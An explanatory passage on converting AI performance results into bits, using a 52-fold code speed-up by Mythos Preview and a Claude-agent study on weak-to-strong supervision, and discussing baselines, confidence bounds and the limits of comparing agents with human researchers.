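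The base-2 logarithm of the 52-fold speed-up is 5.7, which means that the running time has halved 5.7 times. It doesn't measure how rare such a program is. This speed-up compares the running times of two programs, whereas the speed-ups over random search elsewhere in this section compare the numbers of attempts that two searches need. Reaching a 52-fold speed-up would score 1 bit if half of all independent samples from Mythos Preview achieved it, and about 20 bits if one in a million did.

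To get a score in bits, Anthropic would have to choose a baseline and publish the distribution of its results. A baseline of independent rewrites by Mythos Preview, with no chance to time the code and try again, would measure how much testing and revising add. Using complete runs by Opus 4 instead would measure how unusual the newer model's result would be for the older one. If 200 such runs never reached a 52-fold speed-up, the result would score at least 6.1 bits against Opus 4 with 95% confidence. Opus 4's average speed-up of 3-fold isn't enough to calculate this score, because it doesn't show how often Opus 4 does much better than usual.

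The same document reports another result on a scale with a floor and a ceiling. Agents running on Claude worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Like the earlier comparison with regret, this measures the share of the possible gain, so it doesn't depend on how bad the starting point was in the way a speed-up does. But the two efforts had unequal budgets, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Converting it to bits would also require knowing how often some baseline search would close 97% of the gap.
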